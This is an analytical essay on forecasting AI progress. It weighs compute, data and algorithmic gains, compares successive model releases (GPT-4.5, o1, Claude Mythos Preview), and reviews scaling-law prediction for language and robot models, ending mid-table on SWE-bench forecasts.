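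OpenAI's pretraining progress sped up sharply in 2026, but the causes are hard to separate from outside. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the company's loss had fallen about seven times faster since February than it had from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes the change mostly to "long term research and compute investments", and to a lesser extent to automation.

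In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once and used compute that was already available. If so, both g and a were unusually high for a few months, and neither is a good guide to the following year. gw presents this as the default hypothesis but does not claim to know that it is true. It fits Pachocki's account well enough, but neither gw nor Pachocki says how much of the drop came from compute.

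METR's finding on compute at Anthropic doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns only the change in pace. OpenAI's speed-up is much less striking in capabilities. According to 机器之心, METR found no comparable acceleration in the ECI scores of OpenAI's models. The loss is falling seven times faster, but that doesn't justify multiplying a forecast in ECI points by seven.

### Where data belongs

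The division so far separates compute from everything else. That is fine for some purposes, but a company that plans to spend money on better data will want to know how much improvement to expect from data alone, and so will anyone who thinks good data may run out.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran the most direct test. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe (architecture, optimiser and training settings) and a public collection of training text. They trained models on combinations of the two, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 data and the reverse, using up to 10^19 FLOP per model. Since loss is hard to compare between models trained on different text, they scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

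At the largest size, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better recipes 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about 66% of the combined gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency improved 44-fold in total, or just under 1.9-fold a year.

That annual figure is far below Epoch AI's estimate of six. The experiment's small scale probably explains some of the difference, because methods like mixture of experts may help little at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also leaves out post-training and everything that companies have kept secret. Each omission could change the ratio of data to methods, though it isn't obvious in which direction. People who filter training text may also have learned to favour material that resembles multiple-choice exams, in which case some of the 12-fold gain reflects better preparation for the tests.

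*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates a smaller contribution from data, at most about threefold. One comparison of datasets claimed a tenfold gain for its own new collection, but most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of one another. In logarithms, a threefold gain from data is 25% of the roughly 76-fold total that *On the Origin* counts at small scale. Its researchers ran no data experiments of their own and call the estimate highly uncertain.

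A LessWrong comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, uses open models to argue that efficiency has improved a lot even without distillation or synthetic data (training material written by other models). It compares families of models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and finds an efficiency gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag. It also attributes a gain of about twofold to a new optimiser, Muon. The HellaSwag result is good evidence against the idea that all recent progress comes from copying stronger models. But it doesn't rule out better filtering of ordinary text as a cause, and HellaSwag is the test on which Gemini's score jumped after a little extra training on specific websites.

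The table takes Epoch AI's sixfold efficiency gain and 4.5-fold compute growth and splits the efficiency gain in each of these two ways. The figures are rounded.

| Data's part of the efficiency gain | Compute | Data | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 46% | 14% | 41% |
| 66%, from Patel and Han | 46% | 36% | 19% |

If data is counted as part of algorithms, algorithms account for 54% of progress, more than compute. If data is counted separately, the share for algorithms falls to 41% or 19%, and compute becomes the largest single cause in both cases. Using the 19% figure, someone who groups data with compute, as things that companies buy, could say that "inputs" account for 81% of progress. Someone else could use the same evidence to say that algorithms account for most of it. Much of the public argument over what drives AI progress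 is a disagreement of this kind, and a forecasting question about "the main driver" will be ambiguous unless it specifies how to count data.

Synthetic data is harder to classify because the new model's training compute total may not include the compute an older model used to generate it. Distillation has the same problem, which is why Epoch AI left distilled models out of its efficiency estimate. As developers use more synthetic data, a growing amount of compute may appear in the statistics as better data or better algorithms.

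Training tasks for reinforcement learning blur the line between data and algorithms even more. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, which are practice tasks with a way of scoring the model's attempts. Each one is data in the sense that somebody has to write it, and laboratories buy many from outside experts. But such tasks were of limited use for language models until developers had methods that could learn from them at scale, so the methods and the data came into use together. Patel and Han's experiment, like nearly all other work on this question, covers only pretraining. The revenue of companies like Surge AI shows that the laboratories expect a lot from expert tasks, but nobody outside the laboratories has measured how much these tasks improve the models.

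### A range for the share

A reasonable best guess is that better algorithms and data together will supply about 60% of a leading language model's gain over the next year, with a range from 45% to 80%. The low end corresponds to efficiency improving a little over threefold a year while compute grows 4.5-fold. The high end requires a 16-fold efficiency gain while compute doubles. Epoch AI's central estimate of a sixfold efficiency gain gives 54% if compute grows 4.5-fold and 72% if it doubles.

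The range depends heavily on k, which researchers have estimated from three model families from one company, and on compute figures that most developers don't publish. For Anthropic, the upper half of the range is more likely, given what Kaplan and McCandlish disclosed. If a developer has announced a much larger training run, the forecaster should put that run's size into the formula and expect a lower share.

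Splitting the 60% further is more speculative. If data is responsible for 25% to 66% of the efficiency gain, it accounts for about 15% to 40% of all progress, and other methods account for about 20% to 45%.

None of these figures comes from robotics. RoboCat had the same number of parameters as Gato and differed mostly in its data and training method, so in that one case compute may have accounted for much less than 40% of the improvement.

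## What changed between one release and the next

Algorithms and data account for 60% of the gain in an average year, but nearly all of a single release's gain can come from one cause. OpenAI built two successors to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was mostly a larger model. o1 had about the same pretraining as GPT-4o but learned to reason at length before answering, and it improved more than GPT-4.5 did.

The table compares twelve pairs of releases. Gains in C, the capability score, come from Epoch AI's Rosetta Stone paper. Gains in ECI points come from Epoch AI's public index, except for two from Anthropic's own version. "Guess" marks an outside estimate, and "inferred" marks a conclusion drawn from pretraining loss.

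| Release pair | Months | Training compute | Data | New method | Gain in C | Gain in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | 30 | About 10× (guess) | More code, human ratings | Learning from human ratings | No score | No score |
| GPT-4 → GPT-4o | 14 | Secret, probably a smaller model | Audio added | One network for text, images and sound | 0.17 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o → GPT-4.5 | 9.5 | About 10× (guess) | Secret | None known | 0.32 | 8.8 |
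| GPT-4o → o1 | 7 | Same pretraining (inferred), plus reinforcement learning | Secret | Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | 0.51 | 13.9 |
| o1 → o3 | 4 | Same pretraining (inferred), about 10× the reinforcement learning | Secret | Use of tools while reasoning | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.5 → GPT-5 | 5 | Less pretraining (inferred), more reinforcement learning | Secret | Reasoning, already in o1 | 0.56 | 12.4 |
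| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) → 3.7 Sonnet | 4 | Same pretraining (inferred) | Secret | Reasoning, already in o1 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | Secret | Secret | None known | No score | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro → Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | Secret | Secret | None known | No score | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 2.4 | Secret | Secret | None known | No score | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 2 | Secret, probably a larger model | Secret | Research advance, details secret | No score | About 8 (Anthropic's index) |
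| Claude Fable 5.1 → Fable 5.2 | 3 | Secret | Secret | None known | No score | 4.8 (Anthropic's index) |

The first pair ends with the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Both tenfold guesses are based on OpenAI's past practice of using about a hundred times more compute for each whole version number, which implies about ten times more for half a version. The data column is nearly empty because developers disclose even less about their training data than about their compute.

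### GPT-4.5, o1 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 is the clearest recent case of a release that relied on scale. Its pretraining loss was 0.876, against 0.904 for GPT-4o. thezvi notes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in almost three years.

GPT-4.5 gained about as much as its extra compute alone should have produced. With the formula from the previous section and Epoch AI's average k of 0.168, ten times the compute should add 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units of C, and GPT-4.5 gained 0.32. By this calculation, nine months of better methods and data added nothing. The calculation is rough, because the tenfold increase is a guess and the three estimates of k give predicted gains from 0.28 to 0.46.

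By contrast, o1 came out two months before GPT-4.5 and gained 0.51 with no visible change in pretraining loss. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's index puts GPT-4o at 127, GPT-4.5 at 137, o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149, all within about two points of Epoch AI's public scores. A forecaster who had tracked only pretraining loss would have expected GPT-4.5 to beat both reasoning models.

The new method still depended on earlier scaling. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 worked through problems in writing well enough that the company decided to train for this ability directly. The same training might have done much less for GPT-3.

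When OpenAI released o3, it said it had used about ten times as much training compute for reinforcement learning as it had for o1. o3 gained 0.23 over o1 in four months, less than half of what o1 had gained over GPT-4o in seven months.

How much GPT-5 improved depends on which earlier model it is compared with. It gained 0.56 over GPT-4.5, the model before it by version number, in five months, which is a full year's progress at Epoch AI's average rate. It gained 0.14 over o3 in just under four months, slightly less than the average rate. Most of the 0.56 gain reflects reasoning training that OpenAI had already used in o1 and o3. When GPT-4.5 came out, o1 was already 0.19 ahead of it, so anyone who expected GPT-5 to be a reasoning model could have predicted a third of the gain from o1's lead.

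Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about five months after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and gained 7.5 points.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The model had unusual hacking ability, and Anthropic kept it from general release. Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year on the company's index. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend line, or about five months' progress. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, the new model gained roughly 8 points in two months, which would have taken about seven months at the earlier rate.

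Anthropic also estimated that its progress had sped up to 1.86 times the old rate if the fast period began with Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depends on a line through only two models.

Mythos Preview was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models but looked only slightly ahead of the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's public data contain no score for it, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's figures to the public scale. The conversion gives about 161, which may be slightly too high, and it isn't a second measurement because it starts from Anthropic's own scores. Epoch AI's trend line for the whole industry stood at about 159.5 that week, so the model was perhaps 1.5 points above it, within the usual scatter. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, uses the same conversion to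 argue that Mythos was not far off trend.

Epoch AI's index supports the idea that Anthropic was partly catching up. Opus 4.5 was about 4 points below the industry's trend line when it came out, and Opus 4.6 was about 2 points below. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 sixteen days after the Mythos announcement, so any lead Anthropic had among announced models was brief.

Another explanation is that Anthropic trained a larger model. Todd points out that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large. Price is weak evidence of size, and outside estimates of compute are no more reliable. The LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023 2031* guesses that Mythos 5, the version that followed in June, took 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the limit that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under. Mythos could be an exception, but Anthropic says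 outsiders tend to overestimate its compute.

Claude Opus 4.7 provides better evidence that size caused the jump in Mythos. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which is from the tier below, nine days after Mythos, and it was only 1 point above the old line. If Anthropic had found a method that improved models of every size, Opus 4.7 might have jumped too, but it may have been too far along in training to benefit.

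After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said it was confident that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models available at the time. It kept the details secret but gave outside reviewers more information. This explanation is consistent with the new model being larger, since the research may have made a larger model worth training.

Staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, which could have helped with later models but not with Mythos itself. Todd also doubts the figure. Using an outside estimate of 1.6 times, he calculates that AI made overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, too little to explain the jump.

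The last explanation is that Anthropic's index favors Anthropic's models. The two indexes used to agree closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 140.5 on Anthropic's and 141.8 on Epoch AI's. Claude Fable 5, which has the same pretraining loss as Mythos Preview, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index and 162.5 on Epoch AI's. The gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5 is therefore 29 points on Anthropic's index and 21 on Epoch AI's. Anthropic may have tuned its models to its internal tests, knowingly or not. Or its index may contain more programming and agent tasks, as Todd suspects, and Claude may really have improved most at those. Outsiders can't tell which, because most of the tests are private.

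METR's time horizon was too imprecise to settle the matter. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. Todd expected Mythos to reach about 40 hours, longer than any task in METR's collection.

### What later models showed

Anthropic's progress stayed faster than its old pace after Mythos Preview, which suggests that release was not a single lucky jump. Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 9.5 points more than Fable 5 had in June, a rate of about 23 points a year. On the same index, the Claude Sonnet models had gained about 15 points a year between June 2024 and February 2025.

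The three growth rates available in April can be compared with those five months:

- Anthropic's old trend (13.6 points a year) implied a gain of about 6 points.
- The fast trend starting with Opus 4.5 (28.8 points a year) implied about 12.
- The fast trend starting with Opus 4.6 (67.4 points a year) implied about 28.

The actual gain was between the first two forecasts. A forecaster who dismissed Mythos as a fluke would have predicted too little improvement, but one who extended the steepest line would have made a much larger error.

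Extra size can't explain all of the later progress either. Claude Opus 5.5, from the smaller tier, scored 177.4 in September, nearly 3 points above the previous month's Fable 5.1. The unreleased model Anthropic had in November scored 186.3, which was 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. Most likely, a larger model and some catching up made the first jump unusually big, and a real but smaller speed-up continued after it.

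The Fable releases also show that similar gains can have different causes. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with almost no change in pretraining loss (0.248 compared with 0.250), so nearly all of its gain must have come from later training. Fable 5.2 added another 4.8 points while its loss fell to 0.237, the kind of drop that better pretraining produces.

The table lists the dates when companies announced their models, which can be misleading. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had held Mythos back from February to June. If the model was ready in February, Anthropic had it around when it released Opus 4.6, and the two-month gap in the table is mostly due to scheduling. Other companies also test their models before release, so giving only Mythos an earlier date would exaggerate its lead.

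### How often a release brought a new method

The number of new methods in the table depends on what counts as new. The strictest sensible definition requires a kind of training that no released model had used when the predecessor came out. Only GPT-3.5, which was trained with human ratings, and o1 meet it. A looser definition, which requires only that the predecessor lacked the method, adds GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The loosest also includes new kinds of input, new tools and research advances that the developer reports but won't describe, which adds GPT-4o, o3 and Mythos Preview.

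With so few cases, the raw fractions are poor forecasts. If something had happened in none of the twelve releases, they would give it a 0% chance of happening in the next. The usual correction is:

probability = (m + 1)/(n + 2)

If n is the number of past releases and m is the number that had the feature, the formula (m + 1)/(n + 2) gives the right probability for someone who started out treating every underlying rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For the looser definition, it gives (4 + 1)/(12 + 2), or 36%.

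| Definition of a new method | Releases with one | Chance for the next release | Chance of neither a new method nor 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No released model had used it | 2 of 12 | 21% | 71% |
| The predecessor lacked it | 4 of 12 | 36% | 57% |
| Also inputs, tools and secret advances | 7 of 12 | 57% | 36% |

The chance of a roughly tenfold rise in compute is also 21%, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5. It rises to 36% if we also count o3, whose tenfold rise was only in reinforcement learning, and Mythos Preview, whose compute is secret. The two chances in each row of the table add up to a little less than 100% because GPT-4.5 had a tenfold rise in compute without a new method.

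Even with the definition fixed, twelve cases leave the underlying rate very uncertain. Under the looser definition, its 80% interval runs from about 20% to 52%, so forecasters could choose quite different rates without contradicting the data.

The releases with new methods also gained more. Under the looser definition, the three with scores on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gained an average of 11 points over their predecessors (o1, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The five scored releases with neither a new method nor a tenfold rise in compute gained an average of 4.4 points, over slightly longer gaps. But all three releases with new methods made the same change, from answering directly to reasoning first. They are therefore closer to one observation than three, and are weak evidence of how much the next new method will add.

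### Why these frequencies are probably wrong

The table contains too many famous releases like o1, which people remember because it introduced a new method, and too few of the routine updates around it. Epoch AI's thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5, give a less selective sample of twelve steps. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, none of those steps introduced a kind of training that was new to the industry. That makes the corrected estimate 1/14, or 7%, a third of the 21% from the table. But this sample is biased the other way, because it starts just after the last big change.

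Leaving out a single pair of releases can also change the estimate. The table omits GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI probably also raised compute about tenfold. Including it would raise the estimated chance of such an increase from 21% to 27%.

Frequencies per release also become outdated when companies release models more often. Epoch AI found that the top model on the ECI has changed 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, compared with about a year for GPT-4, and the gains from one leader to the next have become smaller. More frequent releases don't make researchers invent new kinds of training more often, so a smaller share of releases will contain one.

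For a forecast of a year or more, it is therefore better to count years than releases. By the strict definition, new kinds of training appeared in two of the seven calendar years from 2020 to 2026 (human ratings in 2022 and long reasoning in 2024). The correction gives (2 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 33% a year. Applying the table's 21% to six releases a year would give a 76% chance of at least one new kind each year, far above the two years in seven observed.

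Secrecy, by contrast, probably makes the estimates of how often important new methods appear too low. Developers may have made undisclosed changes where the table lists "None known". Users could see that o1 was thinking before it answered, but they can't see a better optimiser or cleaner training text. The counts therefore favour methods that visibly change how a model behaves.

The compute column is also incomplete, because it omits compute used outside pretraining. When European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of all training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute for reasoning training and for generating synthetic data. A release with unchanged pretraining may therefore have used far more compute than its predecessor, and some of the improvement that seems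 to come from a new method may come from the extra compute.

As in the yearly estimates, compute and methods tend to change together. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a post on time horizons, gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, which used roughly the same compute as GPT-3.5 but can handle much longer tasks. The post's headline figure therefore combines the effects of more compute and better training, and the author says the data can't separate them.

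The two successors to GPT-4o are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. OpenAI released them within a year of each other, and one differed from GPT-4o mainly in scale, the other mainly in training method. The new training method added about five more points than the increase in scale. But early improvements to a method are often the easiest, and this method was new, whereas OpenAI had been scaling up pretraining since GPT-2.

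## Predicting from smaller models and from planned compute

GPT-4.5 improved roughly as much as its extra training compute implied, so a forecaster who knew about the compute could have predicted the improvement without extrapolating a trend over time. Developers make such predictions about their own models by training a series of small models, measuring how performance changes with compute, and extending the pattern to the model they plan to build.

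### From small runs to a large one

The usual starting point is loss, because it changes more smoothly with compute than test scores do. It tends to follow a scaling law:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here, C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used. The coefficient a sets the size of the rest of the loss, and the negative exponent b determines how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

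Suppose three small models have losses of 2.70, 2.41 and 2.20 after training with 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP. A curve with c = 1.7 and b = −0.15 fits them well. The part of the loss above 1.7 shrinks by 29% with each tenfold increase in compute, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have a loss of about 1.95.

The forecaster then converts loss into a test score. If the second and third models scored 20% and 35% on some test, a fall of 0.21 in loss raised the logit of the score by 0.77. The further fall of 0.25 should add about 0.9, which gives the large model a score of about 57%. This step assumes the relationship between loss and score holds well beyond the models used to measure it.

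OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success in predicting from smaller models. Shortly after training began, OpenAI very accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own codebase, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

OpenAI also predicted scores on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded its predictions before training finished. Most were close, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Larger models had tended to do worse on Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet without being swayed by how it turned out, but GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed the trend.

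OpenAI had two advantages over an outside forecaster. It had trained the small models by the same method as GPT-4, and it knew how much compute GPT-4 would get.

### Estimating the compute

Outsiders can estimate compute from the model and its training data or from the hardware. DeepMind published enough about Gato to do both. It trained the model for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 5.2 × 10^11 tokens in total. Six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens gives:

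6 × 1.18 × 10^9 × 5.2 × 10^11 ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP

The training ran for about four days on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which can each perform at most about 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second. At full speed they would have performed 1.1 × 10^22 operations, so the training used about a third of their capacity. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days would have had to guess that share. Guesses of 20% and 50% would have given 2.2 × 10^21 and 5.4 × 10^21 FLOP, both close enough for most forecasts.

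Cost is a rougher guide to compute, because newer chips do more work per dollar and a company that owns its chips doesn't pay cloud prices. Heim's estimate of $50,000 for Gato comes to about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, $1 million would buy about twenty times Gato's compute. For a model still in training, a forecaster may have to guess the chips, the days and the budget, and outside estimates of Anthropic's compute have tended to be too high.

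### Gato's three sizes

DeepMind trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. It expressed each model's result on a task as a percentage of the expert's score, averaged the percentages within each group of tasks, and then averaged the groups. After the same number of training tokens, the larger models scored significantly higher.

The larger models also learned new tasks from fewer examples. When DeepMind fine-tuned all three on simulated block stacking, the smallest was clearly worse than the others. The middle one did badly after a single demonstration because it fitted that example too closely, but performance still clearly tended to improve with size.

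These results are decent evidence that a somewhat larger Gato would have been better at the tasks it was trained on. They can't show how far the improvement would have continued, because a scaling law has three unknowns (a, b and c) and can usually fit three points exactly, which leaves no data to test whether the curve is right.

Suppose the three models had averaged 40%, 55% and 63% of expert scores. The curve fitted to those scores would predict 73% for a model ten times the size of Gato and level off at 84%. The table shows how the predictions change if the middle model's score changes by one point.

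| Middle model's score | Prediction at ten times Gato's size | Level the curve approaches |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 77% | 116% |
| 55% | 73% | 84% |
| 56% | 70% | 74% |

The prediction for the next tenfold step changes by only a few points. But changes of up to one point in the data could switch the prediction for a huge Gato from beating its teachers to never getting close to them.

The three models were also trained on the same data, so comparing them doesn't show what more data would have added. The curves cover only tasks in the training set, so they can't settle the argument over whether a larger Gato would have generalised to new tasks.

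### Scaling laws for agents that imitate people

Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, studied many more model sizes. They trained transformers on recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a fast team combat game. The full dataset contained 8.6 years of play. Some models learned to imitate the players by predicting their next action, while others, called world models, learned to predict the next image on the screen.

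Loss followed scaling laws like those of language models. To test one of these laws, the researchers trained a world model of 894 million parameters with ten times the compute of the models they had used to fit the curve. Its loss, size and amount of data agreed well with the prediction. They did not run the same test on an agent trained by imitation, which is closer to Gato.

The best way to spend extra compute depended heavily on the design of the agent. One type of imitator split each image into 540 tokens, and another compressed each image into a single item. For ten times the compute, the fitted laws recommend:

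- **Many tokens per image:** about 2 times the parameters and 5 times the data
- **One item per image:** about 5 times the parameters and 2 times the data

Pearce and colleagues describe Gato's design as similar to the first type. If their result carries over, DeepMind should have spent most of any extra compute on more data, although most guesses in 2022 were about parameter count. The result for this type is less certain than the others, because most of the models were still improving when training stopped and the researchers had to fit the law by a less direct method.

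They also checked whether a lower loss led to better play. Using another team's results from Atari games and NetHack, a dungeon game, they found correlations stronger than −0.94 between loss and score. Earlier studies had found only a weak link, perhaps because their models were trained repeatedly on the same limited data and began to memorise it. Robot data is often limited too.

### Scaling in robots

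*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) combined the results of 327 papers and found that robot performance improves as a power law with data, model size and compute, notably faster than performance on language tasks. This supports the general expectation that larger robot models will perform better, but an average over hundreds of different set-ups isn't precise enough to predict how much a particular agent's next version will improve.

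Robotics companies have since run larger experiments of their own. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports tests of a 5-billion-parameter model that learned from recordings made with handheld grippers. After further training on robot data, the model attempted four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in rooms it had never seen. Its success rate rose with the amount of gripper data:

| Gripper data | Success rate | Logit |
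|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | −1.05 |
| 2,500 hours | 53% | 0.12 |
| 10,000 hours | 69% | 0.80 |
| 20,000 hours | 75% | 1.10 |

The last doubling added only 6 percentage points, but in logits it added 0.30, slightly less than the roughly 0.34 from each doubling between 2,500 and 10,000 hours. If later doublings also add 0.30, the success rate would reach about 86% at 100,000 hours, the amount Xiaomi used for its finished model.

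That forecast needs a wide interval. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers usually estimate real-robot success rates from tens or hundreds of trials. With 50 trials, a measured rate of 75% has a 95% interval of about 12 points either way, which is twice the gain from Xiaomi's last doubling. Other studies make it less likely that the whole pattern is due to chance. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success on 25 tasks kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and that trends were similar on three kinds of robot.

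The number of different environments and objects in the training data may be a better predictor than hours of data, though. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes earlier work in which performance in new settings followed a power law in that number. A thousand more hours in the same kitchen might therefore add much less than a thousand hours in new kitchens.

Model size matters too, and small models may stop benefiting from extra data. *Physical AI* cites a report by the company Generalist AI, which trained models on more than 270,000 hours of robot data. Those with around a billion parameters, about Gato's size, stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. Xiaomi's success rate rose from 61% to 75% to 79% as its model grew from 2.6 to 5.1 to 10.5 billion parameters.

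Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of sizes in *ScaleVLA*. They connected existing models that read images and text, with 2 to 552 billion parameters, to the same small network that controls the robot. They trained only that network on robot demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects or surroundings of familiar simulated tasks, the largest model succeeded 45% of the time, and none of the smaller ones exceeded 31%.

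A forecast based only on the smaller models would have missed the largest model's advantage, because success among the Qwen models fell from 29% at 2 billion parameters to 23% at 32 billion. The largest model was a DeepSeek model with a different architecture and training, so its advantage may not come from size alone. It also inserted a real charger in 9 of 10 attempts, compared with 4 of 10 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but ten attempts are too few to measure the gain precisely.

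Gato had to be small to run fast enough, but speed now limits model size less. The 552-billion-parameter system takes about 0.2 seconds to produce a series of actions, roughly twice as long as the system built on a 2-billion-parameter model, though it needs four high-end chips instead of one. A forecast of the next robot agent can therefore allow for a far larger model than DeepMind could have used in 2022.

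### Why loss is easier to predict than task scores

Even when a scaling law predicts loss accurately, the forecaster still has to convert that loss into a prediction of task success. In *Mind to Hand* (2025), a study of robot control, a scaling law that accounts for repeated data gave losses close to the actual ones. But the evidence reviewed in *Physical AI* does not yet establish a reliable link between a robot model's loss and its success at real tasks. In Xiaomi's experiments, increasing the model's size reduced prediction errors much less than adding data did, yet going from 2.6 to 5.1 billion parameters raised real-world success by 14 points.

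Forecasts for language models have the same problem. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, found that compute predicts the average score but not the scores on individual tasks. The average is easier to predict because errors on different tasks partly cancel out.

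*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to how much probability models give the wrong answers. For example, a small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 8%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the options. A larger model might give those two answers 20% and 25%. Its score on the question would fall from 1 to 0 because it would choose the wrong answer, even though the probability of the right one had doubled.

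Tests on five families of language models measured how closely the results on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer's probability was measured relative to the available options only, and it fell further when each answer was scored as right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

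Averaging over many questions removes only some of this noise. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

The pattern for a task could also change with the set-up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, models improved smoothly in one study but not in another, partly because the studies used different numbers of answer choices. Some tasks may look less predictable than they are. Lourie and colleagues found no trend on one reading test when the models had similar losses, but a trend appeared in a study whose models had a wider range of losses.

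The 39% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that a given forecast will work, but it does justify checking first whether scores on the task have risen steadily across existing models. If they haven't, extending the curve to the next model is little better than guessing.

It also helps to compare only models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to ability among such models, even when their size and architecture differ. A developer can keep the data fixed in its own experiments, but a forecaster predicting a commercial successor usually can't rely on this, because the developer has probably changed the data.

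### A forecast of agents' scores for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the best agents with information that outsiders can get. They compared six methods, using either training compute or release date as the input. The one-step methods fit an S-shaped curve directly from the input to a test score. The two-step methods first use a straight line to predict a model's general ability, then a curve to convert ability into a score:

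- ability = c × input + d
- score = σ(e × ability + f)

The constants c and d come from the leading models only, while e and f come from all the models, which provides more data for the second step.

They tried two measures of ability. The first, PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's results across many benchmarks. The second is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

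The methods were back-tested on 38 language models, sorted by release date into four groups. Each method was fitted to the first group and used to predict the second, then fitted to the first two and used to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for leading models on six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Measure of ability | Predicting from compute | Predicting from release date |
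|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Both of the best methods start from the release date. This probably helps because the date reflects better algorithms as well as growing compute. The ranking is uncertain because there were few leading models to test on and some test periods lasted only two months.

The researchers based the real forecast on release date and Elo rating, which are public for nearly all leading models. The method is therefore a time trend with an extra step, and its results provide little evidence of how well compute would have predicted the same scores.

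They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. One was for a simple agent with a few basic tools and a limit of 50 messages. The other was for the best agent anyone had built, which might have better tools, instructions written for the test, or several attempts at each problem. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in the simple agent and 62% in the best one.

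The table compares the forecasts with later results. The January figure for the best agents comes from OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, and the January figure for simple agents comes from a leaderboard that the programmer Simon Willison reported. The later results come from Steel's *SWE-bench Verified*, which collects scores from different set-ups, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which lists tests with a simple agent.

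| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% by February |
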